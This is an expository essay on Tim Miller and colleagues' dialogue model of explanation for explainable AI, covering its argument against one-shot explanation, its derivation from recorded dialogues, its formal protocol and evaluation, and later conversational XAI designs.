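# Tim Miller's dialogue model of explanation for explainable AI

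## Why does Miller argue against one-shot explanation?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the decisions and behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2022) trace the term back half a century to work on expert systems, programs that reason with rules drawn from human specialists. Interest revived with machine learning because its models are often too complex for even their developers to follow.

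Prashan Madumal, Tim Miller, Liz Sonenberg and Frank Vetere, all then at the University of Melbourne, proposed the dialogue model of explanation in a 2018 preprint and published a formal version in 2019. In their model, an AI system explains itself through an exchange in which a person can ask questions, follow up and object.

In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) wanted to change what they call one-shot explanation, in which the recipient gets a single explanation and cannot question, steer or follow it up. Suppose a lender uses a machine-learning model to assess loan applications, turns a woman down and tells her only that her debts are too high. Existing software can generate such an explanation by estimating how much each piece of information contributed to the decision and printing the largest contributor.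 But the applicant cannot ask whether a smaller loan would have been approved, whether the lender counted her student debt, or why her sister, who owes just as much, got a loan. Liao and collaborators interviewed 20 designers about the questions users ask AI systems, and sorted more than 50 questions into nine categories. The lender's explanation answers a "why" question. It doesn't answer "why not a different outcome", "how could I get a different outcome" or "what if this input changed", which are separate categories.

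Miller is a computer scientist and Professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Queensland in Brisbane, according to his staff page there, *Professor Tim Miller*. He did the work on dialogue at the University of Melbourne, where he is still an honorary professor.

Miller began by questioning whose idea of a good explanation the field was using. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) borrowed a complaint from the software designer Alan Cooper, who wrote that programmers left in charge of design build products for themselves ("the inmates are running the asylum"). They reviewed the reading list of a 2017 workshop on XAI and judged 17 of its papers to be on topic. Of those 17, eleven cited no social-science research on explanation, only one built an algorithm on such research, and ten reported no evaluation using data on human behaviour. They offered this small sample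 as an illustration.

### Finding causes and conveying them

Miller's remedy was to learn from researchers who study explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and drew from them the distinction between cognitive and social processes that underlies the dialogue model. In the cognitive process, someone works out the causes of an event and selects some of them. In the social process, an explainer conveys that knowledge to the person who wants it, the explainee, until the explainee knows enough to understand the causes. In the loan case, the cognitive process ends when the software selects debt as the cause. The social process should then help the applicant understand the decision, but a one-line letter only delivers the result. Miller argues that even showing the applicant all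 the causes behind a decision is not yet an explanation, since a lay person would still have to construct one unaided.

Three of his findings bear on dialogue. (Another is that citing causes works better on people than citing probabilities.)

Explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller calls this alternative the foil, a term he takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg give the example of a Mr Jones who opens a window. "Because he was hot" is a poor answer if the foil is turning on the air conditioner, since heat would explain that equally well. It is also a poor answer if the question is why Ms Smith, who sat closer to the window, did not open it. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber think some why-questions, typically those asked out of curiosity,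 are requests for a plain causal story with no foil. But they too hold that people typically ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens, and a refusal letter is often unexpected.

People also explain events selectively, choosing one or two of an event's many causes and favouring those that are abnormal or involve somebody's deliberate action.

Explanations are also social, because the explainer shapes them around what the explainee seems to know already. In one experiment Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, a young man charged with assault after a school fight, and then explained the assault to another person. Some believed the listener already knew about George's character, while others believed the listener knew about the circumstances of the fight. Both groups picked causes they thought the listener had not heard.

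To tie these findings together Miller turns to the social psychologist Denis Hilton, who holds that explanation is a form of conversation. On Hilton's account the explainer first diagnoses the cause and then presents it, and the presentation has to close a particular gap in the other person's knowledge. It therefore falls under the rules that govern cooperative talk in general. The philosopher Paul Grice formulated these as four maxims:

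- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- Quantity: say as much as the listener needs, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

A lender could meet the maxims of quality and manner without knowing anything about the applicant, but it would need to know something about her to meet the maxims of quantity and relation, because how much information is enough and what is relevant depend on her.

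The lender can't get round this by telling her everything, either. Miller cites experiments by Tetlock and Boettger, who asked people to predict a student's grades from the hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. When the experimenters added irrelevant facts about him, predictions became less extreme in both cases. In a follow-up, they told some participants that the facts had come up at random, and the effect disappeared. People evidently assume that a speaker includes each fact for a reason, so adding irrelevant facts to an explanation weakens the effect of the relevant ones.

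### The argument in four premises

Miller does not set out his case against one-shot explanation as a list. Put together from the survey and the 2019 paper, it runs like this:

1. The foil is often unstated. People ask "why?" and leave the alternative they have in mind for the listener to work out.
2. People differ in what they already know, so the same sentence can inform one person and tell another nothing new.
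3. An explainer must select a few causes from many, and the right selection depends on the foil and on the explainee's knowledge.
4. Follow-up questions and objections reveal what a first explanation left out.

The designer of a one-shot explanation therefore has to guess the foil, the background knowledge and the selection in advance, and has no way to learn when a guess is wrong. Miller raises this last problem by asking what a system should do if the person does not accept the explanation it selected.

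The loan case shows how much an explanation depends on the foil. A hypothetical lender caps an applicant's total debt, including the new loan, at 80% of annual income, or at 100% for anyone who has held the same job for two years. The applicant earns $50,000 a year, owes $24,000, wants to borrow $20,000 and started her job eight months ago. The lender refuses because her total debt would be $44,000, which is over her $40,000 limit.

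If her foil is approval ("why did you refuse me instead of lending me the money?"), the useful answer is that the loan would put her $4,000 over the limit, and that a loan of $16,000 would have passed. She might then ask for less today. Now suppose her foil is her sister, who has the same income and debts and was approved for the same loan. "Your debts are too high" is still true, but it doesn't explain why the lender's decisions differed, because her sister's debts are equally high. The useful answer is now that her sister has been in her job for six years and so has a limit of $50,000. With that answer, the applicant might sensibly wait sixteen months and apply again.

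The lender could simply print a rule this short, but real models combine hundreds or thousands of inputs. With so many inputs, contrast is a help as well as a difficulty. Miller adopts Lipton's point that a contrastive question is usually easier to answer than one without a contrast, because the explainer need only find the difference between the fact and the foil and can ignore every cause they share.

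### How far the argument reaches

The premises support the conclusion that a one-shot explanation rests on a guess, but they do not show that the guess is usually bad. Most people whom a lender turns down probably do have approval in mind, and a letter written for that foil would serve them well enough. For cases where asking is impractical, Miller suggests using the normal case as a default foil. For example, a system that has diagnosed glaucoma could compare the patient with typical people who do not have it. He also mentions inferring the foil from a person's gestures or gaze. These methods are ways to improve the guess without dialogue.

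The fourth premise is the weakest, because follow-up questions only help people who suspect that something is missing. An air-traffic case that Miller invented for general readers in *Explainable artificial intelligence* shows the problem. Software warns a controller that two flights will pass too close and explains that they are at 14,200 and 14,550 metres. The controller judges the 350-metre gap safe and dismisses the alert. Ninety seconds later the gap is 230 metres, because the lower aircraft was climbing, which the explanation had omitted for brevity. Miller calls the scenario a strawman, since no real system would leave out something so important, and uses it to show that people tend to overlook factors they cannot see. But the case also counts against dialogue, because the controller had no reason to ask about climbing, and a system that waited for the question would never have mentioned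 it.

People can also feel satisfied with an explanation without understanding it. Liao and Varshney expect users to keep asking questions until they reach an understanding they can act on, which fits Miller's picture. But they also review evidence that people overestimate how much they have learned from AI explanations, and that users of a nutrition app in one study trusted explanations with no useful content about as much as real ones. A pleasant exchange could make this worse. Madumal and colleagues write that iterative explanation "can provide richer and satisfactory explanations", but they don't support this with a comparison to static explanation. Other researchers later ran experiments to test whether people understand more after a dialogue.

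### Should a machine explain as people do?

Even if interaction helps, software could provide it through a menu, a formula or a search tool. To justify modelling it on human conversation, the Melbourne group needs the further premise that an AI system should imitate human explanation because people expect it to. In *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2018) cite de Graaf and Malle's observation that people attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to intelligent machines. They call it "a small step" to assume that people will also use human frameworks to explain what machines do, and add that it is easier for the AI to adapt to people than the reverse. In the preprint they wrote that such designs "should be able to" give more intuitive explanations; by 2019 they presented this as a hypothesis.

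Later work gives the expectation some support. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes that people reason about AI systems as they do about other people, by projecting their own beliefs. A model built on that idea predicted participants' judgements better than three alternatives did. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed 180 people in the UK a picture of a household robot and asked what explanations they would expect from it. Between 64% and 74% of the 1,800 answers, depending on how human the robot looked, implied that it could think, want or perceive. The criterion was loose, though, and even "The fridge was empty" counted, because the robot would have had to notice. Only two answers named an alternative action. Miller thinks such alternatives, or foils, mostly go unspoken, so this result does not refute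 him, but it hardly confirms his view either. Kopecka and Such also caution that the explanations people expect may not be the ones they would prefer or find most useful.

These findings concern what an explanation contains, whereas the dialogue model copies the order in which people ask, answer and object. Someone might well expect a robot to say what it noticed without expecting to discuss it with the robot.

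The most serious objection is that human explanation is partly an art of persuasion. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that people who receive an AI explanation need to understand how the system reached its decision, not to be persuaded that the decision is correct, which makes pursuing plausibility an ethical problem. Miller's survey is open to this objection. He writes that where the aim is to build trust, persuasion could in some cases matter more than conveying the true cause, and a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) starts from the same psychology, including the finding that people prefer a simple explanation to a more probable compound one, and asks whether a system should exploit such limitations or protect people from them. The concern has grown with language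 models, which explain their own answers fluently. According to research reviewed in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), people often find those explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

Miller's survey offers a partial reply. Grice's maxim of quality forbids saying what one believes to be false, so an explainer who follows all four maxims may simplify but may not mislead. Miller also recognises that an explainer who wants trust and an explainee who wants understanding have different goals. The dialogue model lets the explainee object, as people do in conversation, which is a defence against persuasion. However, many XAI methods approximate the system they describe, and as Liao and Varshney note, an approximation can be unfaithful to what the original model computes. If the lender's software names the wrong cause for this reason, a longer conversation will not correct the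 error.

*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* raises a separate objection. It argues that human explanations often give reasons, which present a decision in a favourable light from the decider's point of view, and that it is unclear how a black-box model could have reasons. Miller can concede most of this because he defines explainable AI in terms of the underlying causes of a decision, and a loan model's decisions have causes whether or not the model has reasons.

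### Conversation without words, and earlier attempts

"Conversation" has a broad meaning in this work. Miller states that explanation is a social interaction that need not use natural language, and that people can ask and answer questions by manipulating something on a screen. The loan applicant might drag a slider from $20,000 to $16,000 and watch the decision change, which amounts to asking "what if I borrowed less?" Grice's maxims apply here too, since a good display shows only what is relevant to the question. Madumal and colleagues likewise say they are not proposing text chat in particular. They believe visual exchanges will follow the same model as spoken ones, but left testing this to future work.

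Interest in interactive explanation predates Miller. In the early 1990s Alison Cawsey built EDGE, a system that explained complex principles through dialogue. It kept a record of what the user seemed to know, revised it as the user answered or asked for clarification, and handled interruptions as small dialogues. Johanna Moore and Cécile Paris, working on systems that gave advice, rejected fixed templates for explanations because a template offers no way to recover when the listener misunderstands. Miller suspects that interaction was later neglected because researchers were busy simplifying neural networks, whereas the older programs worked with symbols and goals that suited dialogue. The evidence for EDGE was anecdotal and came from a handful of users, and the formal dialogue models that the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton proposed later were idealised, so Madumal and colleagues turned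 to 398 recorded dialogues.

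## How was the model derived, and what moves does it allow?

The 398 dialogues come from 20 transcripts of six kinds. Madumal and colleagues picked them to vary the number of people explaining and listening, and to cover both speech and typed text.

| Source | Who explains to whom | Dialogues | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court hearings | One person to several questioners | 145 | 5 |
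| Interviews with the same journalist asking | Various guests to the journalist | 88 | 2 |
| 2016 Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots | A chatbot to human judges | 68 | 4 |
| Reddit "ask me anything" sessions | Many people to many others | 50 | 5 |
| Interviews with Malcolm Turnbull, then Australian prime minister | Turnbull to various journalists | 30 | 3 |
| A conversation with Eliza, an early chatbot | A person to the chatbot | 17 | 1 |

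The researchers counted a new dialogue whenever a question raised a new topic, so one transcript yields many dialogues. The Supreme Court hearings averaged 29 dialogues each.

The group analysed the transcripts using grounded theory, which builds a theory from data instead of testing one stated in advance. They first labelled each segment by hand with a code, such as "explanation" or "why question". Then they grouped related codes into categories. Finally, they worked out which steps can follow which and drew the result as a state diagram, which shows the points a conversation can reach and the moves that lead from one to the next.

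The 2019 paper lists 17 codes. Two mark the start and end of a dialogue, and three mark the type of question. Others mark an explanation, the explainee's acknowledgement, the explainer's reply to that acknowledgement, the background to a question, and the "counterfactual case" behind the question, which is roughly Miller's foil. Five codes cover argument, including counter-arguments and concessions. The last two cover return questions, one for the explainer's requests for clarification and one for the explainee's follow-up questions. Neither paper reports whether a second person coding the same transcripts would have chosen the same labels.

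### What the transcripts contained

"What" questions were the most common type, but in the preprint this category includes every question that is not a "why" or a "how", such as "where", "which" and yes-or-no questions. The count is therefore weak evidence of what people wanted explained. "Why" questions, the main subject of Miller's survey, make up less than half of the questions in the data.

In every source except Reddit, a dialogue was most likely to end on an explanation. The coding rule alone could produce this result, so the pattern doesn't show that the explainees were satisfied. When a journalist hears an answer and moves to the next topic, the dialogue ends on an explanation whether or not the journalist understood it. The group points out that the transcripts also leave out nods and other silent signs of understanding.

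Argument was common in conversations between humans, except on Reddit, and rare in conversations with chatbots. People also gave background to their questions when talking to other people, but almost never when talking to a chatbot. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people assumed the chatbot could not use the background. If that habit persists, a system that explains itself will get less help than a human explainer in working out what the person already knows.

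In all six sources, the most common number of clarifying questions from the explainer was zero. This matters for Miller's case against one-shot explanation, which is partly that the explainer has to guess an unstated foil. An explainer in a dialogue could ask for the foil, but human explainers evidently guess too, and rely on the other person to object if the guess is wrong.

### How far do these dialogues represent people seeking explanations?

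Few people in these transcripts are in the position of the refused loan applicant, who wants to understand a decision that affects her. A judge questions a lawyer to test a case, a journalist asks on behalf of an audience, and a politician may prefer not to explain at all. The Loebner judges wanted to find out how human a program seemed. Eliza, a 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist, mostly turns the user's statements into questions and cannot use the answers. The Reddit sessions probably come closest to her situation, since many people there ask out of curiosity, but they are only 50 of the 398 dialogues.

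The courtroom material is the largest share of the data, at 36%, and much of it may not be explanation in the strict sense. Bex and Walton (2011), in *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, distinguish explanation from argument by purpose. An explanation helps someone understand something both sides accept, while an argument tries to convince someone of something in doubt. "The Challenger spacecraft exploded because an O-ring failed" is an explanation, since nobody doubts the explosion. A lawyer's answers to judges are mostly arguments by that test. Argument also turned up in the interviews, so the finding doesn't come only from the courtroom material, but that material probably inflated it.

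People may have argued with the chatbots so rarely because they do not want to argue with machines, or because chatbots of that generation could not sustain an argument. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the second would not apply to a current language model.

In *What do you base that conclusion on?*, Berman (2026) examined 12 excerpts in which doctors explained diagnoses or recommendations, taken from Norwegian consultations, a Swedish textbook and American operating theatres. Explicit requests for an explanation were rare, even though Berman had searched the Norwegian consultations for the word "why", which should have turned up more of them. The doctors often volunteered their reasons. For example, one who proposed a new antidepressant added that the patient had taken the old one for over two months at an increased dose without effect. Twelve excerpts are too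 few to establish a rate, but they suggest that explanations begin with a question less often than one would infer from interviews and hearings, where someone's job is to ask questions.

The group wanted a pattern general enough to hold across settings, and varied dialogues help with that more than typical ones do. A sequence that appears in a courtroom, on Reddit and in a chat with a program is unlikely to be a quirk of any one of them. However, the papers do not report how many of the 398 dialogues follow the finished diagram, or whether it fits some sources better than others.

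### The protocol as a formal game

In 2019 the group turned the diagram into a protocol. They treated the conversation as a dialogue game, in which players make moves under rules, and each permitted type of move is called a locution. They used the notation of the Agent Dialogue Framework (ADF). *A formal framework for inter-agent dialogues* (McBurney and Parsons, 2000) presented an early version of ADF for software agents that bargain, share information or plan together. An existing list of six kinds of dialogue (information-seeking, inquiry, persuasion, negotiation, deliberation and quarrelling) did not include explanation, so Madumal and colleagues added it. Their explanation dialogue begins when the explainer knows something about a topic that the explainee does not, and its aim is to supply that knowledge.

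The whole protocol is a set of five components, ADF_E = (A, L, Πa, Πc, Π):

- A is the set of players: Q, the questioner or explainee, and E, the explainer.
- L is the logical language that represents the topics of conversation, written p, q, r and so on.
- Πa is the set of basic dialogue types. It has two members, the explanation dialogue G_E and the argumentation dialogue G_A.
- Πc is the set of control moves, which open and close dialogues.
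- Π contains every conversation that the players can build from Πa and Πc by repeating dialogues, running one after another, or placing one inside another.

Each of the two dialogue types has its own four components, G = (Θ, R, T, CF). Θ is the set of permitted locutions, R is the set of rules for which locutions may follow which, and T is the set of moves that may end the dialogue. CF is the set of commitment functions, which record what each player is committed to by their statements. The group specified the first three as follows, using the state diagram for R.

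| | Explanation dialogue (G_E) | Argumentation dialogue (G_A) |
|---|---|---|
| Control moves that open it | Begin_Question (by Q), Begin_Explanation (by E) | Begin_Argument (by Q) |
| Locutions (Θ) | explain, affirm, further_explain, return_question | affirm_argument, counter_argument, further_explain |
| Moves it may end on (T) | explain, affirm | affirm_argument, counter_argument |
| Control move that closes it | End_Explanation | End_Argument |

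After Begin_Question, the explainer must either explain or ask for clarification with return_question. After an explanation, the explainee can affirm it, ask a follow-up with return_question, or object with Begin_Argument. The explainer answers a follow-up with further_explain, and answers an objection by conceding, countering or explaining more.

The termination rules have two consequences that the paper does not discuss. First, an explanation dialogue may end on "explain", so a question followed by one answer is a complete and legal dialogue. The protocol therefore allows one-shot explanation, while giving the explainee the option of continuing. Second, an argumentation dialogue may end on "counter_argument", which the diagram assigns to the explainer, so the system can make the final move. If the loan applicant objects that the lender has counted her debts wrongly, the software may reply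 that the count is right and end the argument there.

An explanation can contain an argument through what McBurney and Parsons call embedding. The outer dialogue pauses, the inner one runs to its end, and the outer one resumes where it stopped. In their example, a buyer asks a car dealer which models he has. The dealer asks her budget, she says $8,000, and he then answers her question. In the Melbourne protocol, one explanation can contain many embedded arguments. It can also loop through further questions and answers on the same topic, but a new topic starts a new dialogue.

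This arrangement is stricter than the preprint's, in which explanation and argument were loosely coupled and could occur in any order, so a dialogue could open with either a question or an argument. The 2019 paper still reports that arguments sometimes came first in the transcripts, and it keeps a code for them, but its formal rules place an argument after an explanation. An unprompted opening is now a Begin_Explanation, which only the explainer can make. An applicant who wants to object that "you have counted a loan I repaid last year" would first have to ask a question and wait for an answer.

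The preprint also had a code for preconceptions, the ideas that the explainee already holds about the matter. The 2019 paper omits this code from its list, but its charts still include it. In both versions, a question's foil and background are part of the question, so stating a foil is not a separate move.

### Topics and commitments

Madumal and colleagues left two components empty, including L, the topic layer, which they did not define because topics depend on the application. That is reasonable for a general model, and Madumal (2019) counts generality among the model's strengths in *Explainable Agency in Intelligent Agents*, a summary of his doctoral work. But without a topic layer, the protocol governs only the order of moves. It cannot determine whether an answer is relevant to the question, so it cannot enforce Grice's maxim of relation, which was an important part of the case for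 dialogue.

The other empty component is CF, the commitments. *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation* (McBurney and Parsons, 2009) describes how these usually work. A player who asserts something may have to justify or retract it when challenged, and a question can oblige the other player to respond. A public commitment store records what each player has asserted or accepted. Without such a store, the lender's software could tell the applicant that her student debt counted against her and later tell her that it did not, without breaking any rule. It would also have no record of what she had accepted, which a good explainer would build on.

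The group says it omitted commitments because they "were not observable in our data". But the philosopher Charles Hamblin, whose work on dialogue games introduced the idea, defined commitments by what people say. Bex and Walton report that, on his account, speakers are committed to the statements they make and those they agree to, which any transcript shows. The group's reason holds if a commitment is instead something in the speaker's mind. The rules people follow when their statements conflict would have been harder to discover, and the transcripts may not have settled what they are.

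Berman similarly objects that the model is an abstract formalisation that does not account for features specific to machine-learning predictions or statistical inference. Berman's framework lets the system signal that it has no answer. The Melbourne protocol has no locution for this, although a system that predicts from data will often be asked questions it cannot answer.

### An exchange from Ticket to Ride

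Madumal and colleagues illustrate the protocol with an exchange from their later experiment. The participant was playing Ticket to Ride, a game about building railway routes between cities, with help from an agent that predicted the opponent's plans partly from the opponent's gaze. A hidden person worded the agent's messages. The topic of the exchange, p, is "cities".

The agent first predicts that the opponent, who is looking at the route from Duluth to Omaha, will try to extend it to Kansas City. Nobody had asked for this explanation, so the move is Begin_Explanation(p). The player asks whether the opponent is going to Pittsburgh, a return_question(p). The agent replies with further_explain(p), saying that the opponent will try to extend a path from Pittsburgh through Atlanta to Houston and has looked at that path repeatedly. The player disagrees and names El Paso instead. This objection,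 a Begin_Argument(p), opens an argumentation dialogue inside the explanation. The agent concedes with affirm_argument(p), adding that the opponent is now looking at El Paso and will try to reach it from Little Rock through Dallas. End_Argument(p) then closes the argument.

The example shows a person questioning and correcting a supposed machine, which hardly ever happened in the chatbot transcripts. It also shows how much the empty components matter. The agent predicts three different routes without withdrawing the first two, and the player cannot tell whether it still expects them. The question about Pittsburgh counts as a follow-up only because the topic is as broad as "cities". If the topic were "the route to Kansas City", the question would have started a new dialogue.

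The labels are imprecise in other ways. The player gives no reason for naming El Paso, so in Bex and Walton's terms this is a bare claim, not an argument. The agent's concession also contains a new prediction and a new explanation, but the single label affirm_argument covers all of it. According to the paper's commentary, End_Argument ends the whole exchange, but under McBurney and Parsons's definition of embedding, the explanation should have resumed.

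### The missing check of understanding

The exchange doesn't show whether the player understood why the agent made its predictions. Earlier models included a stage for checking understanding. In *A dialogue system specification for explanation*, Walton (2011) counts an explanation as successful only if it transfers understanding from one party to the other, and tests for this by shifting to a different kind of dialogue, called an examination dialogue. A lender could run a simple version of this test by asking the applicant whether she thinks a $16,000 loan would have been approved.

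Bex and Walton also use examination to test the explanation itself. The explainer tells a story that accounts for the event, the explainee points out an anomaly in it, and the explainer tries to resolve the anomaly. An explainee who is still not satisfied can probe further, for instance by attacking inconsistencies in earlier answers, until the story holds up or fails. Players have ten types of move, five of which are for argument: claim, argue, challenge, concede and retract. The other five let players request an explanation, give one, admit they cannot give one, say they understand, or say they do not understand. Each explanation must receive one of the last two responses.

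Bex and Walton also use commitments in a way that the Melbourne protocol cannot. Players may ask for an explanation only of something both have accepted, and may argue only for something the other has not accepted. The record of commitments determines whether "why?" is a request for understanding or a challenge. When the applicant asks "why are my debts too high?", she may accept that they are and want to know the reason, or she may doubt it and want proof. Bex and Walton would have the system ask her which she means if the conversation so far does not make it clear.

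Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no examination stage. They write that their "examination" is only the explainee affirming that they have understood, and even that is optional, since a dialogue may end on the explanation. They attribute the difference from Walton's models to method. His models are idealised, while theirs is based on transcripts in which people did not test each other's understanding. This is a fair argument against quizzing users after every answer, but the absence of testing probably reflects the choice of transcripts. Judges and journalists do not expect the people they question to check that the questioner has understood. In the preprint, Madumal and colleagues call the inability to evaluate an explanation a key limitation and say they expect that oral examinations or teaching sessions would have given different results. They leave this out of the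 2019 paper.

An affirmation is weak evidence of understanding. "OK" can mean that a person has understood, has given up or wants to change the subject, and even a sincere "OK" may be mistaken. The preprint suggests that a system could analyse affirmations for signs of understanding, but does not explain how. Bex and Walton's required response would not solve this, because it also relies on the explainee's judgement, but it would at least let someone say that they had not understood. In the Melbourne protocol, a confused explainee must ask a follow-up question or object, and a person who cannot tell what is missing may be unable to do either.

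## How was the protocol tested, and what did later designers change?

Madumal and colleagues derived the protocol mostly from conversations between humans, so they tested whether people would also follow it when talking to a machine. They ran the test in a university usability lab, using the railway game Ticket to Ride.

Two people played against each other, and each had to build at least two routes between cities. In a two-player game, a route that one person has claimed is closed to the other, so it helps to guess where the opponent is going and get there first. One of the two, the player, had a software agent to help with this. An eye tracker recorded where the opponent looked, and an algorithm that Miller and others had developed earlier combined this data with the opponent's moves to predict the opponent's most likely routes. The player also saw the opponent's gaze as a heat map on the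 board.

In this Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person, the wizard, wrote the messages that players took to be the agent's. The wizard sat in an observation room, read the algorithm's predictions from a separate screen and put them into words in a chat window. Each message followed a template that gave a prediction and then a reason, which could be that the opponent kept looking at a route, had already built track along it, or both. The researchers used a person because the language software of the time would have limited the conversations, and because they expected players to respond more naturally to something close to human talk.

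Players could type what they liked, start a conversation at any time or ignore the agent, but the wizard had to follow the protocol. If a player made a move that the protocol did not permit, the wizard ended the dialogue and it counted as a failure. If the wizard had no prediction or explanation to give, they had to use a stock reply such as "I'm unable to answer that", which is not a move in the protocol.

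Fourteen people took part, all from the same university and aged 23 to 31. The games had a 30-minute limit and lasted 20 minutes on average. They produced 101 dialogues, about seven per player.

### The conversations that broke the rules

The group labelled the moves in each dialogue and compared the sequence with the protocol. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted. The paper discusses one of the five dialogues that did not fit, [BE][AF][RQ][BA][EA]. The agent offers an explanation (BE), the player affirms it (AF), asks a follow-up question (RQ) and then objects (BA), and the argument closes (EA).

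A player might ask whether the opponent is heading for Pittsburgh, glance at the heat map and type "no, El Paso" before the agent has replied. The protocol doesn't allow this objection until the agent has answered the follow-up question, but players can send messages in a chat window at any time.

Madumal and colleagues attribute all five failures to the lack of parallel moves, meaning that a player cannot open a second dialogue until the first has reached a permitted end. They say the protocol lacks these moves because their transcripts could not accurately capture overlapping exchanges. They propose adding parallel dialogues, which McBurney and Parsons's framework already allows. In the summary of his doctoral work, Madumal calls the omission a weakness and plans to fix it before testing the model in other domains.

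Allowing parallel moves would not make this sequence fully legal, however. The argument opens and closes with nothing in between, but the protocol lets an argument end only on a concession or a counter-argument. The wizard may have caused this by cutting the dialogue short, as instructed.

### What does 96 out of 101 show?

The study shows that the protocol is workable. A person could run a conversation within its rules for a whole game, even though players were free to say anything, and it seldom broke down. The dialogues were also new, not the ones the group had used to build the model.

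The paper acknowledges that the protocol lacks parallel moves and was tested only in typed conversation, while visual interaction may need different rules for combining and ending moves. The paper does not discuss several more serious problems.

The wizard played the agent and had instructions to follow the protocol, so only the players could break its rules. A player who waited for each explanation was unlikely to do so, because the moves allowed afterward cover nearly everything a player might want to say. The group reported that the failures came from players who did not wait, so the 95% success rate mainly measures turn-taking.

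The paper doesn't report how many arbitrary sequences of moves the rules would accept, so the figure has no baseline. A protocol that allowed any move at any time would have scored 101 out of 101. The group also didn't try a rival protocol on the same dialogues, such as Bex and Walton's model, which might have fitted them just as well.

The sample is also smaller than it looks, because only 14 people produced the 101 dialogues. If the dialogues were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the share that fit would run from about 89% to 98%. But one impatient player could account for all five failures, and the paper does not report how the failures were distributed among the players.

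Players also had unusually good grounds for arguing, because the heat map showed them the same gaze data that the agent relied on and let them check its reasons. A refused loan applicant cannot look inside the lender's model, and might object less often or less usefully.

Most importantly for Miller's argument, the study had no one-shot condition and no measure of understanding, so it cannot show that players understood the agent better because they could question it. Madumal did measure understanding in the other half of his doctoral project, which dealt with the content of explanations. There, 120 people received explanations of how a software agent played the strategy game StarCraft II, then watched clips and predicted what it would do next. Explanations built from a model of cause and effect led to better predictions than earlier kinds of explanation did, and people found them more satisfying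 but did not trust the agent significantly more. A similar prediction task in Ticket to Ride could have compared players who talked to the agent with players who only read its messages.

### ConvXAI adds a clarification dialogue

*ConvXAI* (Malandri, Mercorio and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct extension of the dialogue model. It presents a Python tool that adds a conversational interface to any software that explains a black-box model. It also formally adds clarification as a type of dialogue, alongside explanation and argumentation. In the Melbourne protocol, a request for clarification is only a single move, return_question. In a study with 45 people, Malandri and colleagues found that clarifications made the original explanations more useful. This supports their addition, but the study did not test the rules they kept from the earlier model.

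*Towards an Explainer-agnostic Conversational XAI* (Nobani, Mercorio and Mezzanzanica, 2021) outlines the system and gives an imaginary example of clarification. Software has classified an online job advertisement, and a user asks why it ignored the word "senior". The software replies that the word is too general. When asked to explain "too general" to a data scientist, it cites a statistical score. When the user claims to be its developer, it answers that "senior" is on a list of words to skip. The software adapts its answers to what the listener knows, as Miller recommends.

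Nobani and colleagues also asked a focus group of 15 machine-learning practitioners what such a system must recognise, and identified 13 kinds of user intention. Only five were queries about the model, and the rest covered ordinary events in conversation, such as changing one's mind, frustration and misunderstanding. The Melbourne protocol has no separate move for any of these three. The outline does not cite the Melbourne model, so the group seems to have adopted it later.

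### Behaviour trees replace the state diagram

Wijekoon, Corsar and Wiratunga (2022), in *Behaviour Trees for Creating Conversational Explanation Experiences*, took only some of their requirements for a chatbot from the Melbourne protocol. The rest came from a study of how people question a recommender system and from their own knowledge of the field. Their users can still ask, follow up, accept and disagree. However, they objected to state diagrams because these allow only a few fixed paths through a conversation and are hard to change.

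They used a behaviour tree instead, a structure common in games and robotics. Each branch handles one piece of behaviour, such as greeting the user or presenting an explanation. Some nodes run their branches in order until one fails, and others run them until one succeeds. If a user disagrees halfway through an explanation, the current branch can fail and the chatbot moves to the disagreement branch. This partly solves the problem that Madumal and colleagues found, because the user can object before the explanation finishes. It requires more computation, since many branches must stay ready to take over.

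The chatbot starts by asking users how much they know about AI and about the subject. It then offers a list of questions, or lets them write their own, and selects a method of explanation to match. One worked specification is for a loan system whose model was trained on 342,865 applications. An applicant who asks why the lender refused her gets the factors that most influenced the decision. If she asks what would get the loan approved, she gets a set of changes that would reverse it. If neither answer satisfies her, the explanation stage ends anyway, because the designers wanted to avoid repetition.

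Wijekoon and colleagues also added an evaluation stage, a questionnaire in which loan applicants say whether they agree that they now understand the system better. Like an "OK" in the Melbourne protocol, their answers record their opinions of their own understanding without testing it.

Disagreement has limited effect in this design. In a sample conversation, a clinician points out a hairline fracture that the software missed. The chatbot thanks the clinician, mentions that the system is right 83% of the time and promises to use the feedback. It records the objection but doesn't concede or answer it, although the general design allows both sides to present arguments.

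### A similar design with a different origin

In *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence*, Stepin, Budzynska and colleagues (2024) present a dialogue game that is similar to the Melbourne protocol but not derived from it. They do not cite the Melbourne papers. They used the literature on explanation to extend a set of moves that Budzynska and others had proposed for corporate earnings calls. The game and the protocol are similar because both groups draw on Walton and on McBurney and Parsons.

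Their game is for classifiers that follow readable rules. The system makes a claim, for example that a beer is a Blanche, and the user can accept it, reject it or ask why. If asked why, the system might answer that the beer's colour is pale and its bitterness low. The user can then ask what bitterness means, what range of numbers counts as "low", why the beer is not a Porter, or whether there is another explanation. Stepin and colleagues wrote these possible moves as a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building a whole dialogue out of smaller parts. A program can use the grammar to generate valid dialogues or check whether a given dialogue is valid.

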